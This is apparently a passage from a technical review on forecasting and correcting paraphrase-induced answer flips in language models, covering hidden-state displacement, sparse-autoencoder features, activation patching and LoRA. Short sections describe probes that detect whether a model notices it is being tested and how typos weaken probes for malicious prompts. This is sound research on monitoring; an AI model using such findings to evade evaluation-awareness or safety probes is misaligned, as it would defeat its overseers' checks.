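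All three surviving families insert irrelevant material rather than rewording the question, so by the audit's own standard the MMLU experiment contains almost no evidence about paraphrases. It measures how well the predictor detects failures caused by distraction or damaged sentences.

The predictor did about equally well on both groups. Its AUROC was 0.953 on the accepted rewrites and 0.961 on the rejected ones, with failure rates of 8.6% and 7.4%. These rewrites overlap with the training data, so the AUROCs don't measure performance on new questions. They do suggest that a high risk score can't show whether the answer is unstable or the rewrite changed the question. The audit is also preliminary. Its records include default decisions with listed exceptions, so the reviewer may not have examined each pair.

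### Transfer to new rewrites

The ReClor rewrites are closer to paraphrases. Hu and colleagues generated versions with different vocabulary, different grammar or an irrelevant addition, and an AI reviewer approved 707 of them. They applied the classifiers trained on MMLU to these rewrites without refitting. Qwen had answered the original correctly for 604 of the rewrites, and it failed on 15 of those. Gemma failed on 14 of its 680.

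| Predictor trained on MMLU | AUROC, Qwen3-32B | AUROC, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin alone | 0.956 | not given |
| Margin, $D_{\text{in}}$ and gain | 0.926 | 0.934 |
| Margin, $D_{\text{in}}$ and $D_{\text{out}}$ | 0.978 | 0.969 |

In Qwen, the original predictor did worse than the margin alone. It also overestimated the risk, predicting an average failure rate of 0.100 across the 604 rewrites when only 15 (0.025) failed. Correcting for the lower base rate could reduce this error without changing the AUROC.

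With only 15 failures, the ranking results are fragile. If one failure moved from the top of the ranking to the middle, the AUROC would fall by about 0.033, which is more than the margin's lead over the original predictor. In the later ReClor run that also tested gradients, Hu and colleagues refitted the predictor on ReClor, and the refitted version beat the margin. The original predictor's weaker result may therefore come from the weights it learned on MMLU rather than from the measurements it uses.

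The third row of the table is the endpoint version, which replaces the gain with the displacement at layer 54. This adds no new measurement, since

$$D_{\text{out}} = (D_{\text{in}} + \epsilon)\,G.$$

The two versions can still rank rewrites differently, because a logistic regression adds its inputs rather than multiplying them. Suppose one displacement grows from 2 to 4 and another from 50 to 100. Both have a gain of 2, but the second is 25 times as large at the end of the window. The endpoint version uses that final size as an input. The original version can only approximate it by adding a term for the incoming displacement to a term for the gain.

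Hu and colleagues developed the endpoint version after seeing the original predictor score below the margin on Qwen's ReClor results. They fitted its weights only on MMLU, but they chose its form knowing the ReClor results, so the 0.978 is post hoc. The Gemma comparison is a fairer test because they fixed both versions before running Gemma on ReClor. The endpoint version scored higher there too, but the interval for the difference includes zero. On MMLU, the two versions scored almost the same in Gemma.

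Hu and colleagues also tested the original predictor on new rewrites, without looking at Qwen's answers to them until the selection was finished. For 241 new MMLU questions that Qwen answered correctly, a language model wrote rewrites, an automatic check discarded those that changed the task, and the predictor selected the four it rated riskiest for each question. The language model then reworded these further, and the cycle ran three times. Qwen failed on 20.0% of the final selection, compared with 2.5% of a control group that the predictor had rated low risk.

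Within the final selection, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.709 for the margin. This is better evidence than the original MMLU result because the window and weights were both fixed in advance. The risky rewrites had no recognisable wording in common. Hu and colleagues grouped them by type of text change and found that no group gave a reusable rule for causing failures.

### The parts along and across

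A gain above 1 may suggest that the window enlarges the difference between the two wordings, but it can also shrink that difference while adding a new one. To separate these effects, write $\delta_{\text{in}}$ and $\delta_{\text{out}}$ for the displacement vectors at the two ends of the window, and define

$$1 + q = \frac{\delta_{\text{out}} \cdot \delta_{\text{in}}}{D_{\text{in}}^2}, \qquad r = \delta_{\text{out}} - (1+q)\,\delta_{\text{in}}.$$

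The vector $(1+q)\,\delta_{\text{in}}$ is the part of the outgoing displacement that lies along the incoming one. The remainder $r$ lies across it, at a right angle, because

$$r \cdot \delta_{\text{in}} = \delta_{\text{out}} \cdot \delta_{\text{in}} - (1+q)\,D_{\text{in}}^2 = 0.$$

Pythagoras's theorem then gives $D_{\text{out}}^2 = (1+q)^2 D_{\text{in}}^2 + \lVert r \rVert^2$. Dividing by $D_{\text{in}}^2$, writing $\rho = \lVert r \rVert / D_{\text{in}}$ and ignoring the tiny $\epsilon$ leaves

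$$G^2 = (1+q)^2 + \rho^2.$$

Suppose the displacement has size 10 when it enters the window and size 14 when it leaves, and $q = -0.1$. The squared gain is 1.96, and the squared component along the incoming direction is $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so the squared transverse component $\rho^2$ is 1.15. The window has shrunk the original difference from 10 to 9 and added a new difference of about 10.7 at a right angle to it.

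Most of the extra gain in Qwen's failures was of this new kind. Between layers 52 and 54, on the 54 questions that had both failed and successful rewrites, the average squared gain was 0.441 higher for failures than for successful rewrites of the same question. The squared transverse part accounted for 0.384 of that difference, or about 87%. Between layers 54 and 56, the transverse difference reversed slightly, to −0.045, which helps explain why the gain stopped being useful there.

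### Why equal gain can have opposite effects

The gain depends on the size of the new part but not on which way it points. Take an incoming displacement of $(10, 0)$. The outgoing displacements $(9, 10.7)$ and $(9, -10.7)$ both have size 14, so the gain, $q$ and $\rho$ are identical. Suppose the original margin is 2.0 and its gradient at layer 54 is $(-0.1, 0.2)$. To a first-order approximation, the two margins become

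$$2.0 - 0.9 + 2.1 = 3.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2.0 - 0.9 - 2.1 = -1.0.$$

The first rewrite makes the answer more secure and the second flips it, but no predictor based only on $M$, $D_{\text{in}}$ and $G$ could distinguish the two rewrites.

Hu and colleagues tested whether this matters in Qwen by exchanging directions between two rewrites of the same question, one failed and one successful. At layer 54, they replaced the failed rewrite's transverse direction with the successful one's and left $q$, $\rho$ and gain unchanged. This rescued 33 of 44 failures (75%). Random directions that changed the state by the same amount rescued about 39%, so much of the effect came from removing the harmful direction. The reverse exchange depended more on the specific direction used. Giving successful rewrites the failed direction made 34% of them fail, compared with about 1% for random directions. On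 ReClor, the exchange rescued five of seven failures and made two of seven successful rewrites fail.

Experiments that alter hidden states directly also show that the effect of a change depends on more than its size. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) compared equal-sized changes to the direction and length of hidden states in the Pythia models. Changing the direction damaged next-word prediction up to 42.9 times as much as changing the length, but changing the length did more harm on a test of subject-verb agreement.

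### Moving a failed rewrite back towards the original

The simplest intervention shrinks the whole displacement. Hu and colleagues replaced the rewrite's last-token state at layer 54 with

$$h_{54} + \alpha\,(h'_{54} - h_{54}),$$

where $\alpha = 1$ changes nothing and $\alpha = 0$ inserts the original question's state. They tried this on 187 failures from questions that also had successful rewrites.

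| Share of displacement kept, $\alpha$ | Average rise in the margin | Failures rescued |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.11 | 17.6% |
| 0.50 | 2.27 | 51.3% |
| 0.25 | 3.48 | 69.0% |
| 0 | 4.79 | 80.7% |

Shrinking the displacement rescued steadily more of the failures. Even complete replacement left about a fifth of them wrong, because the other token positions still held states from the rewrite. Enlarging the displacement made 4.8% of successful rewrites fail at $\alpha = 1.25$ and 9.6% at $\alpha = 1.5$.

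Random controls are needed here too. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) found that 20.7% of insertions still produced the correct answer when the inserted hidden state was replaced with a random vector of the same length. Hu and colleagues moved the states of 72 failures in Qwen halfway back to the original, which rescued 51.4% of them. Random movements of the same size rescued only 2.8%, and random movements at right angles to the correction rescued 1.6%. The correction therefore works because of its direction, although this direction differs for every pair of wordings.

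They also applied corrections of the same size at six layers. The average rise in the margin grew from 0.02 at layer 40 to a peak of 0.47 at layer 54, then fell to 0.42 at layer 56. The window that best predicts failures in Qwen also ends at layer 54.

That match doesn't always hold, so the best layer for a forecast may be a poor place for a repair. When Labiosa and colleagues restored original hidden states one layer at a time, recovery in Phi-3.5 was greatest in layers 1 to 8, well before the layers where failures could be separated from successes. Across the layers of Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, recovery tended to be lower where the states were farther apart (correlations of −0.72 to −0.88). Their experiment studied different errors and restored the states fully instead of applying a fixed-size correction, so it doesn't contradict the Qwen result.

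Results from Gemma are further evidence that reducing the displacement does not necessarily correct the answer. Inserting the original's last-token state at layer 38 reduced the displacement at layer 45 but rescued only 4 of 24 failures. In another test, Hu and colleagues moved failed states in directions taken from other families of rewrites, and then in mirror images of those directions that ended equally close to the original state. The mirror images reduced the later displacement more on average (2.17 compared with 0.92) but produced 3 rescues in 96 trials, compared with 5 for the borrowed directions.

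### Correcting a single component

Hu and colleagues then looked for one part of Qwen that might be responsible. While the model processed the rewrite, they replaced the last-token output of one component, either the attention operation or the small network in layer 53 or 54, with that component's output from the original question, and let the later layers recompute the answer. They also made the reverse replacement in the original question. Each component's score was the average of the benefit to the rewrite and the harm to the original, minus the same average for random changes of equal size.

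The first test, on all eligible rewrites, showed no clear effect. The scores were −0.07 for grammatical changes, 0.03 for irrelevant additions and 0.09 for changes of vocabulary, and all three intervals included zero. The replacement reduced the displacement at layer 54 by about 10%, but this did not reliably improve the margin. Only three of the 244 rewrites were failures, and the replacement fixed none of them.

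An analysis of other questions suggests why the average was so small. Among rewrites that left the answer correct, 154 lowered the margin and 160 raised it. Moving a component back towards the original helped the first group (score 0.38) but harmed the second (score −0.40), because it undid a helpful change. The similar counts also suggest that rewording is about as likely to strengthen an answer as to weaken it, which fits the margin baseline's assumption that the average shift is close to zero.

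In the revised test, which concentrated on failures, Hu and colleagues chose the attention output of layer 54 as the target before collecting results on 250 new ReClor questions. Replacing it corrected 13 of 27 failures, while 108 random changes of equal size corrected none. Averaged over all rewrites, the effect was again indistinguishable from zero. The method can therefore correct some failures, but it requires having the original's hidden states and knowing which rewrites have failed.

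### The same rewrite in a different option order

A last experiment tested rewrites with the answer options in all four rotations of A, B, C and D. It covered 538 rewrites of 189 questions that Qwen had answered correctly in every order in their original wording. Qwen failed 37 times, on 32 different rewrites. It failed on 28 of these in only one order, on three in two orders, on one in three orders, and on none in all four.

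A rewrite that failed with the options in one order therefore had about an 11% chance of failing in any other given order. This is six times the overall failure rate of 1.7%, so the wording matters, but it usually caused a failure only when combined with a particular order.

The corrections also depended on the order of the options. Using the original's attention output from the same option order fixed 16 of the 37 failures. To test whether this output simply pushed the model towards the correct letter, Hu and colleagues also tried random corrections and corrections from other questions with the same correct letter. The random ones never worked and the same-letter ones worked in 10 of 148 attempts, so the letter alone can't explain the effect.

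Inserting the output from an original with a different option order made Qwen choose the original's letter in 25% of cases, even though that letter now belonged to a wrong answer. The insertion was about five times as large as the usual correction, so its size may explain part of the effect. With an antonym question, a state copied from the original could similarly push the model towards a "yes" that is no longer correct.

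For yes/no questions, the equivalent test is the second run with "no or yes". If flips depend on order as strongly as these failures do, many flips found with one order would not occur with the other, and a forecaster trained on them would partly learn the prompt format. Using both orders doubles the number of labelling runs but lets the experimenter train and test on flips that occur in both.

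## Tracing flips to features and testing them by intervention

The size of a displacement shows how far a rewording moved a hidden state, but not what changed in it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can split the displacement into parts that a researcher can examine one at a time. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few active features, each with its own direction. Training it leaves the language model unchanged.

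### How a sparse autoencoder works

For each feature $i$, the SAE compares the hidden state $h$ with a stored vector $e_i$ and keeps the result only if it passes a threshold $\theta_i$:

$$z_i = e_i \cdot h + b_i, \qquad f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The number $f_i$ is the feature's activation. The SAE then rebuilds the hidden state as $h \approx c + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $c$ is a constant. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few features.

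Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, applied an SAE to layer 17 of MedGemma-4B. The SAE represents each hidden state, which has 2,560 numbers, using 16,384 features, of which about 77 are active at a typical token. It belongs to Gemma Scope 2, a collection that Google trained on its general Gemma models rather than on MedGemma. They found that it still reproduced about 99.7% of the variance in MedGemma's hidden states on both medical and general prompts. The remaining 0.3% could matter to a close yes/no decision.

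Subtracting the activations for two wordings splits the displacement into features. With the margin's gradient $g$, a first-order estimate of the change in margin is

$$g \cdot (h' - h) \approx \sum_i (f'_i - f_i)\,(g \cdot d_i).$$

Suppose feature A's activation changes by 200 units and each unit moves the margin by 0.001 logits, while feature B's activation changes by 50 units and each unit moves the margin by 0.02 logits. Feature A contributes 0.2 logits and feature B contributes 1.0. Ranking the features by change in activation would put A first, although B's contribution is five times as large.

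The search for features behind flips therefore ends with an intervention:

1. Collect pairs of wordings that get different answers.
2. Run the SAE on the last-token hidden state of each wording and subtract the activations.
3. Rank the features by how much they change across the pairs.
4. Measure the highest-ranked features on pairs that get the same answer.
5. Remove a feature's change from the hidden state and see whether the original answer returns. Repeat this with control features.

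Step 4 is necessary because some features change whenever the wording does. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a score for features that repeatedly change in the same direction when a prompt varies. Across 27 SAEs and eight language models, the changes it selected also appeared on separate prompt variants. A feature's change can therefore be reproducible but unrelated to flips.

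### FlipBank and feature 3818

Sadanandan and Behzadan followed this procedure with MedGemma-4B's answers about the Boston X-rays. They kept 158 flips in which both answers were unambiguous and the two questions had an embedding similarity above 0.95. This set, FlipBank, covers 142 images and 23 findings. The answer changed from yes to no in 94 flips and from no to yes in 64.

Feature 3818 was consistently among the features that changed most. In one case, MedGemma answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" with a logit margin of 8.75, but no to "Is pleural fluid present?" with a logit margin of −0.625. The feature's activation rose from 0 to 268 between the two questions. A margin of 8.75 means a 99.98% probability of yes, so a margin-only baseline would have rated this answer very unlikely to change. Across FlipBank, the change in the feature's activation had a correlation of 0.71 with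 the shift in the margin.

Part of such a change can come from the SAE itself. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that in SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active, rare features often switch off under a paraphrase. A threshold can cause a similar jump, because a value just below it gives an activation of zero. But feature 3818 had an activation of 23 on the question "Big heart?", so its threshold must be below 23. The threshold can therefore account for less than 23 of the rise from 0 to 268, and the underlying value $z_i$ must have risen by at least 245.

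### Formal wording or something else

Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude in *PSF-Med* that feature 3818 responds to formal clinical language. They argue that a high activation makes the model more likely to answer no. They compared the feature's activation on "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" (342) and "Any evidence of X here?" (68) to rule out a response to particular words.

In the LoRA study, the same researchers reject the distinction between formal and casual wording. They tested 16 prompts on one image and found an average activation of 344.5 for questions about the presence of a finding and exactly 0 for questions about ruling it out. The activations for similar wordings in the two papers are hard to reconcile:

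| Wording | *PSF-Med* | LoRA study |
|---|---|---|
| "Does this show...?" | 0–50 | 296 for pneumothorax |
| "Can you see...?" | 0–50 | 140 for a tumour, 185 for lumps in the lungs |
| "Is there evidence of...?" | 302–386 | 0 for a mass, 0 for pulmonary nodules |

Neither explanation fits the pleural effusion case, since both questions ask about presence and neither is casual. One of the example flips in *PSF-Med* also goes in the opposite direction to the one predicted. MedGemma answered no to "Does this show atelectasis?" and yes to the more formal "Is there evidence of lung collapse?"

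Labels of this kind have proved unreliable in other studies. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) amplified features that seemed to represent a chatbot's disclaimers about being an AI. The writing changed to a contemplative voice in one model and to "we" in another, so the labels described when the features were active rather than what they caused. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features by contrasting reasoning with ordinary text. In many of their tests, 45–90% of the selected features became active when they inserted a few words associated with them into text without reasoning. A forecaster can use a feature without a correct label, but a wrong label gives a poor idea of which new wordings will activate it.

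### Removing the feature

To test whether feature 3818 causes flips, Sadanandan and Behzadan subtracted its change from the paraphrase's hidden state,

$$h'_{\text{patched}} = h' - (f' - f)\,d,$$

and let the later layers recompute the answer. In FlipBank, this undid 44.8% of the margin shift on average (95% interval 40.1–49.5%) but restored the original answer in only 23 of the 158 cases. A partial recovery often leaves the margin on the wrong side of zero. If a paraphrase moves it from +1 to −2, undoing 45% of the shift brings it back only to −0.65. In 43 cases the recovery was below 25%, and in such cases the feature had usually changed much less.

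The controls for this experiment are weak. The same patch moved the margin by an average of only 0.03 logits on 158 pairs with matching answers. But the patch subtracts the feature's change, so it does almost nothing when the feature has barely changed, and shifts in opposite directions could cancel in the average. For the pleural effusion case, the LoRA study compares a recovery of 28% for feature 3818 with 8% for ten other features, but those ten had barely changed in that pair, so this comparison doesn't control for the size of the intervention either.

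Clamping, which sets a feature to zero on every input, is a better control and needs no second wording. On 4,407 Boston questions, clamping feature 3818 reduced the any-flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8% and accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Clamping feature 11042, which has a similar average activation, reduced the any-flip rate only to 15.4%. On PadChest, clamping feature 3818 reduced the any-flip rate from 42.4% to 33.8%.

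The clamping result is therefore good evidence that the feature helps cause some flips. It doesn't show that clamping makes the answers more accurate, since a consistent answer can still be wrong. Rewriting questions into the template "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" is much simpler than clamping but had a smaller effect, reducing the Boston flip rate to 12.4%. Combining the template with clamping reduced it to 9.2%.

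### Fine-tuning the layers around the feature

Sadanandan and Behzadan then used the feature's location to decide which layers to retrain. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction. A weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, apart from a scaling factor, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices. For a matrix with 2,560 rows and columns, a rank-16 correction has about 82,000 trainable numbers, compared with 6.6 million in the full matrix.

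Because feature 3818 is at layer 17, they added corrections to layers 15 to 19. They trained on 500 pairs of wordings with known answers to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[D(p \,\|\, p') + D(p' \,\|\, p)\big] - \ln p(y) - \ln p'(y),$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the yes/no probabilities for the two wordings, $y$ is the correct answer and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities match. The two logarithms penalise wrong answers. Without them, the model learned to answer yes to everything, which made it perfectly consistent and reduced its accuracy to about 50%.

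| Test set | Flips before | Flips after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 158 questions | 14.6% | 4.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% |
| PadChest, 250 questions | 13.6% | 7.8% | 66.4% | 69.4% |

Only 23 of the 158 Boston questions flipped before training, so these 158 are not the FlipBank cases. The drop in accuracy is three questions and could easily be due to chance.

The training worked, but the guidance from feature 3818 didn't improve it. On 355 validation questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the average absolute difference in margin between two wordings after training different layers:

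| Layers trained | Average difference, in logits |
|---|---|
| None | 1.87 |
| 0–10 | 0.26 |
| 5–9, chosen at random | 0.30 |
| All 34 | 0.34 |
| 15–19, guided by the feature | 0.38 |
| 25–33 | 0.70 |

Ordinary LoRA on all layers did slightly better than the guided version. So did LoRA on five randomly chosen layers, which is the fairest comparison because it trains the same number of layers. The differences between the best four versions are small and lack error bars, so their order could change with another training run. The flip rates don't distinguish the versions, because all of them eliminated flips on this set. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that early corrections work well because they stop the sensitivity from developing.

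### The 0.16% flip rate

The LoRA study cites a pair-level flip rate of only 0.16% on standard sets such as *PSF-Med* as a reason for building FlipBank, but doesn't give the counts behind it. That can't be MedGemma-4B's rate on the Boston questions, because different versions of *PSF-Med* give 4.8% and 6.7%, 30 to 40 times as high.

The any-flip rate also rules out a flip rate of 0.16% per pair. If 15.6% of questions flip on at least one paraphrase, and each question has an average of 4.65 paraphrases, then at least $15.6/4.65 = 3.4\%$ of the pairs must flip. At 0.16%, the 23,241 Boston pairs would contain only about 37 flips, too few to supply the 158 in FlipBank.

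Dividing 158 by the roughly 92,000 pairs in both X-ray collections gives 0.17%, so the 0.16% figure may be close to the share of pairs that passed FlipBank's filters rather than a flip rate. Neither paper confirms this. The higher rates are better for estimating how often a forecaster will raise false alarms.

### Swapping states between two framings

An intervention can also transfer a whole hidden state instead of one feature. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *StateSwap*, using the kind of reversal that Ahn and Yin studied in multiple-choice questions. A support framing asks which options are correct, and an elimination framing asks which are wrong. The two framings are therefore not paraphrases, but they have the same answer key. Gao and colleagues converted every reply into the set of options that the model considered correct.

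Gao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GLM-4-9B on 4,607 questions from MMLU and 1,015 from a Chinese medical exam, using deterministic decoding. They ended every prompt with a token absent from the models' training data, and padded the instructions so that this token had the same position in both framings. They recorded the token's hidden states under one framing and inserted them into the run with the other, in layers 11–20 of Qwen and 21–40 of GLM. The models then wrote out their reasoning and answered. Gao and colleagues had chosen these layers because, on 50 other questions, the two framings were easiest to tell apart there.

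The swap made some right answers wrong but corrected a larger number of wrong ones. The table's last column follows from the two accuracies and the reported overlap between the questions answered correctly.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, support | Accuracy, elimination | Right under only one framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 65.5% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 66.3% | 18.3% → 17.6% |
| Qwen, medical | 77.1% → 80.3% | 74.4% → 77.5% | 18.6% → 16.0% |
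| GLM, MMLU | 66.5% → 69.2% | 68.7% → 72.4% | 21.1% → 17.3% |
| GLM, medical | 75.9% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 77.9% | 17.8% → 14.9% |

The inserted content mattered, since replacing the states with zeros or random samples changed the replies much more than the swap did. But pooling the answers from both framings without any swap gave Qwen 80.2% on the medical questions, while Gao and colleagues got 81.6% by pooling the swapped runs. Much of the benefit could therefore come from reading the question twice rather than from the framing. Swapping states between two wordings of the same framing would test this.

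Gao and colleagues used two wordings for each framing and counted a question as correct only if both runs succeeded, so part of the rise in accuracy may reflect better agreement between the wordings. They counted a run as successful if its list included the right option, even alongside wrong ones.

### Why a cause can fail as a predictor

Suppose that every formal rewording raises feature 3818 by 250 units and lowers the margin by 1.3 logits. An answer with a margin of 0.8 before rewording would flip, while one with a margin of 3.0 would not. The feature causes every flip, but it changes by the same amount in the stable cases, so its AUROC for predicting flips is 0.5. The original margin would predict them perfectly. The framing study has the same limitation, because a hidden state can reveal which framing the model received even on questions it answers consistently. Separating the framings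 therefore doesn't identify the unstable questions.

In *PSF-Med*, clamping any one of the five features that changed most in FlipBank reduced the flip rate by 18–31%. Clamping together the five features that best predicted flips after feature 3818, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.68, reduced it by only 10%. The two groups share no features, so the four features other than 3818 in the first group were worse predictors of flips than the five in the second, even though clamping them had a larger effect.

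Association and causal effect can even have opposite signs. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), the scores used to select features were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of changing those features, and had the opposite sign in 21–50% of cases. Effects can also depend on the prompt's wording. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites experiments in which the same intervention had the intended effect for some wordings and the opposite effect for others. The experiments in which Mishra and colleagues disabled a head in Qwen and Hu and colleagues replaced an attention output likewise provide evidence about causes, not forecasts.

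Feature 3818 seems somewhat predictive of flips, with an AUROC of 0.76 at layer 17, compared with 0.58 at layer 10 and 0.59 at layer 25. But Sadanandan and Behzadan don't describe a held-out set for these scores or compare them with the margin. Choosing the best of thousands of features also inflates its score. If 1,000 useless features were compared on 158 flips and 158 stable pairs, the best would reach an AUROC of about 0.6 by chance.

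In the LoRA study, the feature also changed by more than 10 units in 3 of 30 stable pairs (those with matching answers), and by 140 or more in two of them. Suppose it changes in 80% of flips and 10% of stable pairs. Among 1,000 pairs with a flip rate of 4.8%, an alarm based on this change would catch 38 of the 48 flips and raise 95 false alarms. The 10% figure comes from only 30 stable pairs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

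### What a held-out test would have to show

In a fair test, evaluators would choose the feature, its layer and its threshold on training questions, then score every pair from other patients, with flips at their natural rate. FlipBank can't serve as the test set because it has no stable pairs and the researchers used it to find the feature. A forecast from one prompt could use only the activation on the original wording, because measuring the change in activation also requires running the paraphrase.

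That activation could still be useful combined with an intervention. The experimenter could set feature 3818 to zero at the last token, then to a typical active value such as 300, and check whether the answer changes. This can't affect earlier tokens, so the model would only have to recompute that token through the last 16 layers, which takes far less computation than running a paraphrase. A question whose answer changes would get a high risk score.

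Such a score would be worth using only if it raised the AUROC of a baseline that already includes the margin and the direction of the answer, with a paired interval for the gain that excludes zero. It would be most valuable if it predicted flips like the pleural effusion case, where the original margin is large and the baseline misses the flip.

The result should also hold for a second SAE trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose, cited in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), found that SAEs trained on the same data but from different random starts learn substantially different features. Sadanandan and Behzadan expect another SAE to contain a feature with the same role but a different number, but they haven't tested this.

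## Testing a forecaster on new wordings and setting its threshold

A forecaster that predicts the effects of rewording can itself be sensitive to wording, because its inputs are hidden states, which change with every paraphrase. Suppose a probe gives "Is there pleural effusion?" a flip risk of 0.2 and "Is pleural fluid present?" a risk of 0.6. With the any-flip label, all wordings in a set share one label, so the two scores can't both be right. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, a clinician would get a warning only if they typed the second question.

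Anyone who labelled the flips has already run the model on every wording. If they saved the hidden states, scoring every wording with the forecaster takes almost no further computation and shows how much the predicted risk varies between wordings of the same question.

### How much a probe depends on its prompt

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* measured this dependence in probes for evaluation awareness, which are supposed to detect whether a model has noticed it is being tested. Each probe's direction is the difference between the average hidden state on prompts that announce a test and the average on prompts that suggest ordinary use. The probe's score is how far its AUROC is from 0.5 at the best layer.

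The experiment paired each of six ways of announcing a test with each of six ways of suggesting ordinary use, which gave 36 versions of the probe for each model. The task text was identical in all of them. Directions built from the same pair of framings but different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 (an angle of about 68°) for directions built from different pairs of framings.

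A researcher who tried only one framing could have concluded either that test awareness increases with model size or that it decreases. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between the probe's score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the framing, and it was positive for 21 of the 36 framings.

More test questions would not have solved the problem. The reliability of a comparison between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

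$$R = \frac{V}{V + F/k + Q/n + E/(kn)},$$

where $k$ is the number of framings and $n$ the number of question sets. The variance $V$ comes from real differences between models, $F$ from framings that affect the models differently, $Q$ from question sets that do so, and $E$ from everything else. With one framing and one question set, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited questions would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. If the real differences between models were as large as published scores suggest, about nine framings would be enough for the conventional target of 0.80.

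For a flip probe, the framing is the instruction around the question, such as "Answer yes or no" or "Reply with one word". The experimenter can record each question under several instructions and report the AUROC for each instruction. The similarity of 0.37 may exaggerate the problem for flips, because the probes it compares were defined by a contrast that the framings supplied, whereas a flip probe learns from the labels of many questions.

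### What happened to other probes when the text changed

No study in this section takes a forecaster of yes/no flips and tests it on new wordings. The closest evidence comes from probes for truth, correctness and malicious prompts.

The largest drop in performance is in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026). For each of five models, Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. A linear probe distinguished the two copies' hidden states with an AUROC of at least 0.9997, but this fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded questions. Results were similar for changed words, changed sentence structure, and translation into another language and back.

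Something other than the paraphrases may have caused this collapse. Probes trained on the same questions kept an AUROC above 0.99 on MMLU for four of the five models, although MMLU questions share very little wording with the training questions. A probe that depended on exact phrasing should have failed there too. Zolfaghari also reports that the copies in the paraphrase test may have had different fine-tuning settings, because the original computing environment was lost.

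That difference could matter a great deal, because probes can recognise a particular fine-tuning run regardless of its content. In a control experiment, a probe distinguished two copies fine-tuned on random data with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00. If the main probe did this, it could fail on new copies even without any rewording. Testing it on the new copies with the original questions would separate the effect of the new copies from the effect of rewording.

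Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, studied whether the information itself survives a change of wording. They altered true and false statements with typos, negation, unusual word order, and translation into French and Spanish, then trained a new probe on each altered version. They measured how unusual the text was by its perplexity,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right),$$

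where $p(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$ after reading the earlier ones. On simple factual statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B began with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and lost accuracy as perplexity rose. Since these probes had trained on the altered text, adding unusual wordings to a training set may not fully restore performance.

Haller and colleagues also tested an output score, the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether each statement was true. This score deteriorated faster than the probes as perplexity rose, with a slope of −0.64 compared with −0.43 for the linear probe. The answer margin could deteriorate similarly, so a fair test has to measure both the forecaster and the margin on the new wordings.

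David, Fomin and LeVi found in *Latent Undertow* that ordinary typos can make probes worse at detecting malicious prompts. A single typo rotated the hidden state at the affected token by 43° to 56°, although the effect had mostly faded about ten tokens later. With about three typos per message, the share of malicious prompts caught by a probe that used one token position fell by 12 percentage points, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

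Adding misspelled messages to the training data reduced this loss to 3.7 points. David and colleagues reduced it to 0.6 points with a simpler method, adding a short fixed text after the user's message and taking the hidden state from there. Flip probes on chat models may already have some of this protection, because the last token of the prompt usually belongs to the formatting that follows the question.

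In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a much more robust signal. They trained a probe on Qwen2-7B to separate correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions. They then tested it on unseen questions, with each answer in its original form and with four added openings, such as "The answer is:" and "Simply put,". The AUROC was 0.926, compared with 0.998 on the training answers.

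Most of that decrease probably came from the new questions. Similar probes scored between 0.91 and 0.94 on unseen questions with the answers in their original form, so the added openings seem to have made almost no difference. But this is a mild test, because adding an opening changes neither the question nor the last word of the answer, where the probe takes its input. By contrast, replacing "pleural effusion" with "pleural fluid" changes the words that identify the subject of the question.

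### Tests of increasing difficulty

The experimenter should freeze the whole forecaster, including its layer, weights and threshold, before any of these tests, because small technical choices can matter as much as the data. In the evaluation-awareness experiment, choices such as which tokens to average and which layers to include accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other single factor.

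The easiest test uses new questions with familiar types of rewording. This set should contain a natural mixture of flips and stable cases within each type of question, because otherwise a probe can raise its score by recognising the type, as the frozen DECOY probe did.

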